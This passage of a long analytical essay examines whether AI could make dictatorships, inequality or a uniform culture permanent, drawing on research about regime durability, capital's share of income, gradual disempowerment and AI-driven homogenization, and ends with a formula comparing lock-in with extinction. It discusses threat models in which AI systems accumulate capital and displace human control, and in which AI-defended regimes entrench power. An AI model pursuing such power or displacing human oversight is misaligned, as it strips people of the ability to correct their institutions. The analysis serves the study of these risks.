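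These rates may be too high even for a world without AGI, because they are averages and the most durable regimes face much lower risks. Suppose that half of all regimes have a 13% risk of ending each year and the other half have a 2% risk. About 7% of all regimes would last a century, nearly all of them from the more durable half. Applying the average risk of 7.5% to every regime would instead predict that fewer than one in a thousand would last that long. Anyone trying to entrench power would presumably copy the more durable regimes.

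AGI could lower the rate much further by removing the usual causes of collapse. If it eliminated 90% of the yearly risk, the median regime would last about 140 years instead of 14. Eliminating 99% would raise the median to about 1,400 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk about 70,000 times lower than the historical average. Finnveden and colleagues' argument therefore requires an institution that AGI runs and defends, not merely a dictatorship with better surveillance.

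The rate at which regimes fall could also rise. If AI made political and technological change ten times faster, a regime might face ten years' worth of danger in each calendar year. Its chance of falling each year would then be about 40%, the historical chance over a decade, until it found a way to protect itself.

None of the 280 regimes controlled the whole world, had a ruler who did not age, or could do without human soldiers. A regime with all three advantages would be so different that we could learn little about it from the historical average. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, future autocracies will still depend on generals, heirs and neighbours, and the historical average will be a much better guide.

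## Whether AI could make inequality permanent

Inequality could persist without a ruler defending it or anyone planning it. The same families could keep the largest fortunes as governments change, while most people stay at the bottom. So far, inequality has not been permanent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2022), the economist Thomas Piketty discusses how the world has become relatively more equal since the end of the 18th century. Those who fear permanent inequality think that wages and workers' bargaining power have kept it in check, and that AI could remove both.

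### How wages have limited inequality

Wages are much more equal than wealth. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Capital here means everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and computers.

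Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%.

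Wages have also kept the accumulation of capital from widening the gap. When the rich save more and buy more equipment, each piece earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise indefinitely without strong redistribution. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because production needed workers as well as machines. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

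They think Piketty will probably be right about a future in which capital is abundant and machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute. Owners could then keep adding robots without running short of workers, and their share of income would approach 100%. People without capital could no longer work their way up, because AI would also found and run the new companies. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive.

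The last step is political. Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to many workers who could easily organize. If so, people whose work nobody needs may lose political power too, and with it the means of winning redistribution. Hadshar's point about governments funded by AI companies also applies here. *Position* (2026) urges legislatures to tax the tokens that AI models process before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

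### Gaps that grow and gaps that freeze

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to settle at a very high level after full automation if everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same share of income, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. The income Gini would be perhaps 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. All fortunes would grow at the same rate, so a family with a thousand times another's wealth would continue to have a thousand times as much, though the poorer family might still become far richer than it is today.

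Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines a scenario in which inequality becomes permanent because everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so nobody can rise by investing more cleverly. Christiano had earlier suggested in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machine intelligence might bring a "substantial crystallization of influence", which he found plausible but far from certain.

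If growth rates differ, the gap widens instead. When one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 5%, the ratio between them doubles about every 15 years and grows about a hundredfold in a century. Two fortunes that both earn 10% will diverge at the same speed if one owner reinvests all the returns and the other spends half of them.

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and also to earn higher returns, partly because only large investors can buy into many fast-growing private companies. Such companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI might help small savers pool their money and get similar returns, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the difference in returns would disappear.

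If the wealth gap stays fixed, owners keep their current ranking, but if it grows, the most patient owners can overtake the rest. The difference hardly matters to people who start with nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have no net wealth on which to earn returns. As with political power, their exclusion could continue even if the group at the top changed.

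### How far wages could fall

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require machines to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital to accumulate forever. Endless accumulation is difficult because rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new hardware must keep earning more than 33% a year even as the stock of hardware grows. Once it earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

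Income would still be extremely unequal. Suppose capital receives 70% of income, the Gini is 0.9 for capital income and 0.4 for wages, and people rank in the same order in both. The Gini for all income is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, well above South Africa's record. But workers would still earn 30% of all income, so some of them could save, and strikes would still hurt employers. Albrecht's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that the inequality would be permanent than to doubt that it would be large.

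Wages might also survive because people want some things from other people, such as live concerts. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction. But their quantity can grow without limit, while the number of human performers cannot. Eventually each doubling of *K* reduces the value of one more unit by more than half, so total spending on machine-made goods falls relative to spending on human-made ones. Labour's share of income then rises towards 100%.

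Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. Land will stay scarce too, and governments may always want more weapons than their rivals have. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people may prefer to spend that time on much better machine-made entertainment. Wages could rise even as labour's share fell.

Less complete automation might still leave some people worse off. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a scenario in which automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. The economist David Ricardo came to believe that machinery was harming workers in a similar way during the Industrial Revolution, and Krugman notes that economists still debate whether Ricardo was right.

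In the model of Growiec and colleagues, wages keep a stable share of income if AI remains a tool that people have to operate. This case is the closest to the view of AI as a normal technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to increase inequality without expecting most people to lose their economic leverage.

### What has broken up fortunes before

Apart from taxation, the main things that have broken up fortunes are inheritance, inflation, war, revolution and the rise of new industries. Most of them would work less well after full automation.

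Families have often lost their rank by dividing their wealth among many children. Over 30 years, a fortune growing at 10% a year ends up about four times as large as one that starts equal but grows at 5%. Splitting the larger fortune among four heirs would cancel that gain if the smaller one went to a single heir. Alexander doubts that such division would end inequality, because some rich families would divide their wealth and others would not. Heirs have also squandered fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect more owners to prevent this with trusts that limit what descendants can spend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects medicine to end aging in such a world, in which case there might be few inheritances to divide.

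Inflation destroys the value of money and bonds, as it did for German savers in 1923. It does much less harm to people who own factories, robots or computers, which would be the main source of income after full automation.

War destroys physical capital. But if robots could double the capital stock every year, an owner who lost half their capital could replace it in a year. That owner would still fall behind rivals who had lost nothing, so war could change who was richest without helping people who own no capital. Past wars also gave ordinary people some leverage, because governments needed them as soldiers.

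Revolutionaries have seized property, as in Russia after 1917, but loyal AI police and soldiers would make this much harder. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because they could cause destruction, even if nobody needed their labour. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on their essay that biological weapons, for example, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, he added, governments would have a reason to want fewer people living freely.

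Rapid growth has displaced the rich too. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) gives the example of the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became minor or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital that earned far more than farmland. Landowners could not easily invest in every new business, and they could not tell how much a factory on their land would earn, so they charged too little rent to capture its profits. Managers and founders also knew more about their companies than distant investors did.

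Even a small, repeated loss to newcomers is enough to dilute old fortunes. If newcomers take 1% of the incumbents' remaining share of wealth in each round of growth, the incumbents lose half of their original share after 69 rounds and 99% after about 460. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so these losses happen sooner.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's billionaires would stay on top forever, but it is less encouraging for everyone else. The newcomers who displaced the aristocracy were people, whereas Millidge is concerned with an economy in which the newcomers are independent AI systems that accumulate their own capital. Humans as a whole would then be in the aristocracy's position, and their share of wealth would shrink even if they lived better than before. If AI remained property and could not own anything, existing owners would lose much less of their share in this way and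 would have a better chance of keeping their rank.

### While governments can still tax

Taxation could undo extreme inequality even after full automation. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less fair than wages. Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the rich once economic growth no longer depended on rewarding them.

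Taxes would not have to be very high to close a frozen gap. If a government took 2% of all capital each year and shared it out equally, and everyone continued to save and earn at the same rates, each person's distance from the average would halve in about 34 years. A growing gap would require a higher tax. In the example with growth rates of 10% and 5%, the government would have to take about 4.5% of the faster-growing fortune each year just to keep the ratio between the two fortunes constant.

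The main obstacle to taxing capital is that owners can move it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, they will have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A tax haven might grow so fast that other countries could no longer put pressure on it, so Trammell and Patel think the tax would have to be global.

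Albrecht replies that owners could escape even a global tax by saving less. Workers would then have less capital to use, so the tax would lower wages as long as labour still matters. That would be a serious loss, but workers wouldn't necessarily be worse off overall, since they could also receive the revenue.

Whether the government redistributes capital or income also matters. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality are giving everyone a share of capital and paying a basic income funded by capital taxes. Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital itself, because payments alone would let a few people keep owning everything that produces wealth.

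Inequality between countries may be harder to reverse than inequality within them. After full automation, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. People in a poor country cannot vote to tax owners in a rich one, and there is no world government to tax those owners for them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of governments and much else without any AI seizing power and without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, although it is easy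 to overlook because it has always been there.

Companies that replace workers with AI, or let AI make decisions without close human supervision, would outcompete those that don't. Labour has received about 60% of US income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As people earned less, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. At first people might grow richer while their share of the economy shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

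Governments would need people less as taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could draft laws too complex for citizens to understand. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what to enact and even what the law was. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI could create and spread ideas without human help.

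Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people could use one of these systems to repair another. One system can harm another just as easily. Tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same, then use the new laws to grow further. Profit and international competition would also push all the systems away from human control at the same time.

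Their third reason is that fixing one part of society may weaken people's influence over another. Suppose a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI. Those people now rely on its payments while it no longer needs their taxes, so the economic fix has reduced their influence over the state. If the government also protects them from harmful AI-made content, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the government would help only if AI had not already distorted the culture that shapes their opinions.

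Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because strikes, votes, protests and refusals to carry out orders, which people normally use to correct a society's mistakes, would all weaken together. Past governments and economies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people, but with AI they would no longer have to. A country that held back from adopting AI could fall behind, leaving power with the countries whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that it could end in extinction. But they believe people can still intervene now, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing revenue from AI.

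### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička expects conflict and organized resistance to change its course. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank they believe will fail. Fear of losing control to AI could produce a political movement long before AI has replaced most workers.

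This objection is strongest for the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. It weakens later, because the resistance Jedlička has in mind depends on leverage that people would be losing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some people to resist, but think competitors would displace them. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, and neither paper estimates how long people would be able to resist.

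Even if people did lose their influence, the argument only gives reasons why regaining it would be difficult. It does not prove that they never would, so it does not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for calling a loss permanent.

A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a repost of Millidge's essay, argues that a peaceful handover would be much less troubling if AI systems deserved control over the future as much as human children do. This argument concerns the value of an AI civilization and doesn't make the handover any easier to reverse.

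### After owners capture the government

If a government can still tax, inequality lasts only as long as voters or politicians allow it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that they decide to end it. Inequality then has an 87% chance of ending within a century, and an even chance of ending within about 34 years. If the owners of AI capture the government and reduce the chance to 2% per century, inequality has an even chance of ending within about 3,400 years. The Gini coefficient could be the same in both cases, so the level of inequality alone is a poor guide to how permanent it is.

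Extreme inequality could lead to capture, since the rich can use their wealth to influence elections and laws. This may be avoidable if governments tax capital early and people keep some power that doesn't depend on their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if support payments replace wages without giving people any such power, they could reduce poverty and still make capture easier.

Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if people keep democratic control. If a small group gains control, he thinks it would probably share some of its wealth but keep its power and nearly all of its lead. Because the economy would be so rich, a very small tax could let everyone live in great comfort. He calls such support charity because recipients would have no leverage to demand it.

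## Whether AI could make a uniform culture permanent

People who have lost power or wealth can still disagree with those who took it. In a uniform culture, that disagreement would disappear too, and how long that lasted would depend on how the culture became uniform. People might all rely on similar AI output but remain able to stop. A language or a body of knowledge might vanish because nobody passed it on. Or people might design later minds, human or artificial, that never want an alternative. Most research on AI and culture measures how similar people's work is now, which is little evidence of how long the similarity will last.

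### What happens when people stop using AI

Using AI makes people's creative work slightly more alike on average. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) found this in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, which combined 61 results from 19 studies. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

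The effect on a whole population depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked participants to write very short stories or to suggest, for example, why the stars might be disappearing one by one. They define diversity as the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen answers. If a fraction *x* of people use AI, diversity is

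(1 − *x*)²*H* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*B* + *x*²*A*,

where *H* is the dissimilarity between two people working alone, *A* between two AI users, and *B* between one of each. With invented values of 1 for *H*, 0.9 for *B* and 0.6 for *A*, diversity falls to 0.85 when half the population uses AI and to 0.6 when everybody does. In the study it fell fastest when users simply copied the AI's answer. A mixture of models and more back-and-forth between user and AI preserved more of it.

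If everyone gave up AI, the formula would return to *H*, as though nobody had ever used AI. But former users may not go back to thinking as they did before. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for five days to list unusual uses for everyday objects. On the last of those days, the average similarity between answers was 0.53 in the ChatGPT group and 0.38 in the other group. A day later, when nobody used ChatGPT, the figures were 0.36 and 0.33, and after a month they were 0.39 and 0.33.

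Most of the gap closed overnight, but two fifths of it remained a month later. The students' creativity scores, though, mostly fell back to the level of the other group. This is thin evidence for a lasting effect because it comes from one small group and a single follow-up with a different object, and nobody has followed former users for years. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity outlasts AI use, but they call this evidence preliminary, and Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that it rests on few studies.

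People can also recover diversity without giving up AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) finds that writers move away from the AI's first suggestions as they keep working, and regain much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

Stopping AI use may be unpleasant, however. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help with reading comprehension and then lost it. They solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had help, and they skipped more. The experiment measured only the immediate effect, so practice might restore the skill. But people who find it harder to work without AI have a reason to go back to it.

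Waiting for new models may not help either. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 language models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of real users' requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Someone who switches from one company's model to another's now gets less variety than they would have a few years ago.

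The size of such trends is uncertain because common measures of similarity can vary with text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined a finding that conservative Reddit users began to sound more alike after late 2022, while liberal users changed much less. When they replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. Some measures are much less sensitive to length than others, and Patel and colleagues list response length among the things later work should check.

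Similar wording can also hide different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to data-science competitions. After ChatGPT's release, programmers rapidly converged on 42 as the arbitrary number that starts a random process. AI seems to have standardized how they wrote and assembled their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they tried.

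### When models learn from people who learn from models

Even a uniform culture that people were free to abandon might last if AI changed what they believed. Language models learn from what people write and prefer. People adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers then train new models on what those people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

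Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also draws on the AI's belief, which is based only on people's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again when it comes back to them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each round trip multiplies the recycled evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, the population is certain never to settle on the truth.

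With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Weights of 0.11 give a product of 1.21, so recycled evidence grows almost 14,000-fold in 50 round trips, while new measurements only add up one at a time. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues add that the threshold isn't necessarily easy to reach in a large population, because people tend to give each source less weight as the group grows.

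In the model, the false belief is permanent only if people's trust in the AI stays high. Each person's own measurements are kept separate from what the AI has told them, so anyone who stopped listening would return at once to a belief based on those measurements alone. Real people would find this harder, since they can't always remember which of their opinions came from a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people. The agents held opinions taken from Reddit debates and consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. They started out divided, but on all four topics they ended up close together near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the agents were copies of one small language model, had instructions on how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence about the world. The simulation shows that the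 loop can produce agreement, but not whether people would later break out of it.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models for about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, particularly concepts about morality, politics and religion. The trend in that variety turned downwards at each of three model updates, as one would expect if models trained on newer human data reinforced popular ideas. Over the whole period, though, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures showed a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occur. People's messages to a chatbot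 are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and a year is too short to show that a belief is locked in.

Another model of the loop gives a more hopeful result. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study writing style, and suppose that each author keeps a preferred style while feeling some pressure to write like the AI. If *c* is the strength of that pressure, the same for everyone, author *i* ends up with the style

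(1 − *c*)*r*ᵢ + *cq*,

where *r*ᵢ is the author's preferred style and *q* the AI's. The difference between any two authors shrinks to 1 − *c* times the difference between their preferences. Retraining the AI on what people write changes *q*, the style everyone is drawn towards, but it doesn't bring the authors any closer together. Personal models can preserve differences too. Qiu and colleagues object that a personal model merely makes the echo chamber smaller, but their concern is error and Thejaswi and colleagues' is sameness. People with personal models could all be wrong in different ways, and could then still correct one another.

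If *c* is 0.8, differences between authors fall to a fifth of their original size. All of them would return to their preferred styles once the pressure ended, because the model holds preferences fixed. If children instead grow up preferring whatever style their parents used, differences fall to a fifth in every generation, and to less than 1% of their original size after three. Ending the pressure would then not restore the differences, because parents would not have passed on their preferences for other styles.

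The AI's side of the loop should be easier to repair. USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, quotes the researcher Daryani as saying that narrow training is "very hard to undo". But developers who have kept a wide range of older human writing can train a new model on it, though they may not want to.

### What archives can bring back

Languages have disappeared throughout history, and some have returned. For many centuries Hebrew had no native speakers, but Jews went on using it for prayer, study and correspondence. In the late 19th and early 20th centuries, families and schools made it an everyday language again. Cornish died out as a community language by about 1800. Twentieth-century revivalists rebuilt it from medieval plays and other texts, borrowed from Breton and Welsh to fill the gaps, and disagreed for decades about its spelling.

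An archive can preserve vocabulary, grammar and literature, which enthusiasts can use to revive a language. The revived language will be partly new, because the archive can't preserve what nobody wrote down, such as jokes, intonation, and much that speakers knew but couldn't explain. People may also lose the ability to read the archive. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years, until scholars deciphered them in the 1820s with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which carried the same decree in hieroglyphs and Greek.

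Beliefs can vanish in the same way. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Much of what historians know about the sect comes from its persecutors.

AI could speed up such losses or slow them down. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on Hakka, a Chinese minority language, suggests that AI tools which favour dominant norms will reduce dialect variation even when they preserve meaning. But AI might also help people produce more in minority languages without much loss of variation, according to the paper. Nobody has yet established how AI affects the way minority communities speak.

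Variety is hard to recover once it is lost. *A Self-Organized Tower of Babel* (2025) simulates competition between languages. Several languages can coexist if they are all present at the start, but under the same conditions, new languages rarely take hold in a simulation that starts with only one, because a new variant needs enough speakers before it can spread. A society that valued variety might therefore find it much easier to keep languages alive than to restore them.

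The loss of an unrecorded language is as irreversible as the extinction of a species. People who lose one can still speak another, invent words in it and disagree about what matters. They lose particular ways of thinking but keep the ability to develop others.

### Minds that never want anything else

A lost culture can be revived only if somebody wants to revive it. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. With enough knowledge of biology, parents might choose their children's preferences as well. A dictator could use this ability to create subjects who sincerely support the regime and would never rebel, so the dictator would not need to watch them.

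The same technology could make a culture permanent without a dictator or anyone else enforcing it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, moral progress depends on new people growing up without a strong push towards their elders' views. Parents who chose children with their own values, and companies that built AI with the values their customers approved of, might together end that process without intending to.

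Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent. Digital people might do this by editing the code or neural weights that store their preferences, and biological people perhaps by altering their brains. MacAskill thinks ordinary social pressure might be enough to make this common. For example, a community might expect its members to make themselves permanently disgusted by views it regards as racist or communist. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher combined with a wish never to lose that wish. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people who change themselves will hold power for a very long time.

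If a thousand communities each used design to fix their own values, their cultures would remain permanently different but could no longer learn from one another. A single culture would result only if people already agreed when the technology arrived, or took their designs from a few suppliers. Today's convergence may matter most because people might design the next generation while it lasts, even if they could otherwise have reversed it within a generation. MacAskill similarly argues that when people become able to design new beings, they could entrench whatever moral norms prevail at the time.

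Designers would also make mistakes. If one mind in a million doubted the prevailing values, a population of 10 billion would contain 10,000 doubters. In an ordinary society that might be enough to start a movement, as small groups did against slavery. Here the doubters would have to persuade minds built to be unpersuadable, and any community that noticed the fault could correct it in the next generation. Uniformity would be most secure if designers gave people a resistance to argument as well as the same values, because otherwise a few errors might undo it.

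All this requires technology that doesn't exist. Today's developers can shape an AI's behaviour only imperfectly, and the drift that threatens a regime's AI would threaten designed values too. If AI develops as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, children will continue to form values different from their parents' for a long time.

### Why variety helps people correct mistakes

A permanent culture would be a loss only if its values were wrong, but people inside it could not find out whether they were. Qiu and colleagues cite the belief that the sun circles the earth and the acceptance of slavery as examples of errors on which a population might converge. People eventually abandoned both because some of them disagreed and could argue with the rest. Harmful ideas can also die out with the communities that hold them, as Kulveit and colleagues note, but only while other communities exist.

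A rare moral insight is more likely to arise in a larger group of independent thinkers. Suppose one person in 10,000 has such an insight. A group of 1,000 independent thinkers then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 100,000 is almost certain to. A billion minds copied from one design might count as a single thinker for this purpose. The insight also has to spread, so variety is useful only if people listen to one another.

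Variety also has disadvantages. People with different values find it harder to cooperate and sometimes fight. If one person in 10 million wanted to destroy everything and had the means, a group of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of including such a person, but a group of 10 million would have a 63% chance. Shared conventions are also useful in themselves. Thejaswi and colleagues note that these conventions make writing clearer and easier to judge, but also show that people may conform too much, because a writer gains personally from sounding fluent while the benefit of being distinctive goes partly to others.

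These drawbacks are reasons to limit what any one person can destroy and to agree on some common rules. They are weaker reasons to settle every question of value permanently, which would give up the option value of keeping some disagreement.

Designed preferences could therefore be almost as permanent as extinction if they spread to every group with power and made people resist changing them. Dependence on similar AI output is far less permanent because people can stop relying on it. Each language loss is final, but the overall effect is also far less permanent than extinction as long as people can still create something new. Even a fully designed culture would leave minds in existence, and a flaw in the design or contact with aliens might one day revive disagreement among them. Its exit rate could still be extremely low, because designed preferences could remove the desire to leave, which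 is usually where escape from a bad situation begins.

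## How to weigh duration against severity

A contented, uniform culture might last as long as extinction and still do much less damage, because its people would be alive and many might live well. A cruel dictatorship might be worse than extinction while it lasted but collapse after a few hundred years. Ranking these outcomes requires combining how bad each one is with how long it lasts.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the loss from an event is the area it removes. Extinction removes all the area after it occurs, while lock-in lowers the curve for as long as it lasts and perhaps for some time afterwards.

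On this approach, a small change in the chance of survival can be worth exactly as much as a small permanent change in how good the future is. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. Raising that chance to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, and so does making every later moment 1.25% better. Similarly, a permanent 5% fall in value is as bad as a fall in the chance of survival from 80% to 76%. The length of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides.

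The method assumes that one can work out the value of each period separately and add up the results. Ord notes that many moral views allow this, including some that count inequality at a given time as bad in itself. The method does not fit a view that ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. It also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, so it misses part of the objection of someone who thinks a dictatorship wrongs its subjects as well as making their lives worse.

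### A formula for temporary lock-in

A permanent loss is easy to compare with extinction, but comparing a regime that may eventually fall requires another step. The model below uses simple arithmetic with invented inputs and is meant to show which assumptions matter. It does not come from the literature.

Suppose civilization produces one unit of value per century, and each century has a chance *e* of being its last. Civilization then lasts 1/*e* centuries on average, so extinction today would lose 1/*e* units.

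Lock-in instead removes a share *d* of the value of each century. Each century, the locked-in state also has a chance *h*, the exit rate, of ending while civilization continues. The total chance that lock-in ends is therefore *e* + *h* per century, so it lasts 1/(*e* + *h*) centuries on average. The loss during that time is *d*/(*e* + *h*).

The chance that the locked-in state ends before civilization does is *h*/(*e* + *h*). If that happens, civilization still has 1/*e* centuries ahead of it on average, but a share *s* of their value stays lost. This lasting damage adds *s*/*e* multiplied by *h*/(*e* + *h*). Adding the two losses and dividing by 1/*e*, the loss from extinction, gives

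loss relative to extinction = (*d*·*e* + *s*·*h*) / (*e* + *h*).

The result is a weighted average of *d* and *s*. The weight on *d* is *e*/(*e* + *h*), the share of civilization's expected remaining life spent locked in. The weight on *s* is the share spent after the lock-in ends.

| Case | *d* | *e* | *h* | *s* | Loss relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long future, temporary lock-in | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 4.5% |
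| Long future, permanent lock-in | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0 | – | 50% |
| Short future, temporary lock-in | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0 | 45% |
| Long future, temporary lock-in with lasting damage | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05 | 9% |

In the first case, civilization can expect to last 100,000 years and to spend about 9,000 of them locked in. That is longer than recorded history, but only about 9% of the total. In the second case, nobody ever escapes, so the loss is *d* however long civilization lasts.

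The third case has the same exit rate as the first, but civilization can expect to last only 1,000 years, about 900 of them under lock-in. This lock-in lasts a tenth as long as the first and does a tenth of the damage. It ranks much closer to extinction only because extinction would destroy so much less in this case. An exit rate of 1% per century is therefore high for a civilization with a long future and low for one with a short future. How close a regime comes to being permanent depends on the ratio of *h* to *e*.

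The fourth case shows that a regime can do as much damage after it ends as while it lasts. People lose 50% under the regime and only 5% afterward, but the later loss lasts ten times as long, so the total is the same. A dictatorship that fell after 9,000 years might leave behind extinct languages, a bad division of star systems, or values that nobody thought to question again.

The formula also treats extinction as the loss of everything that would have followed. Anyone who expects a replacement civilization should count extinction as less bad, which raises every percentage in the table.

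### Discounting and growth

Economists often discount later benefits, giving them less weight than earlier ones. In the formula, a discount rate acts like a higher *e*. A 10% chance per century that civilization ends reduces the expected value of each later century by a further 10%, and so does caring 10% less about each century than about the one before. A discount rate of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% per century. In the first case, this rate raises the loss relative to extinction from 4.5% to about 45%, as in the third case.

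Discounting makes lock-in look worse relative to extinction, but only because it also reduces the loss from extinction. In the first case, it reduces that loss from 1,000 centuries of value to the equivalent of about ten. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the loss is equivalent to less than two centuries, and the argument from irreversibility is much weaker for both outcomes.

Ord rejects discounting of this kind. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit to someone else arrives, and moral arguments for treating people equally no matter when they live. He accepts that uncertainty about how long humanity will survive has a similar effect, but the formula already includes this through *e*, so adding a discount for extinction risk would count the same risk twice.

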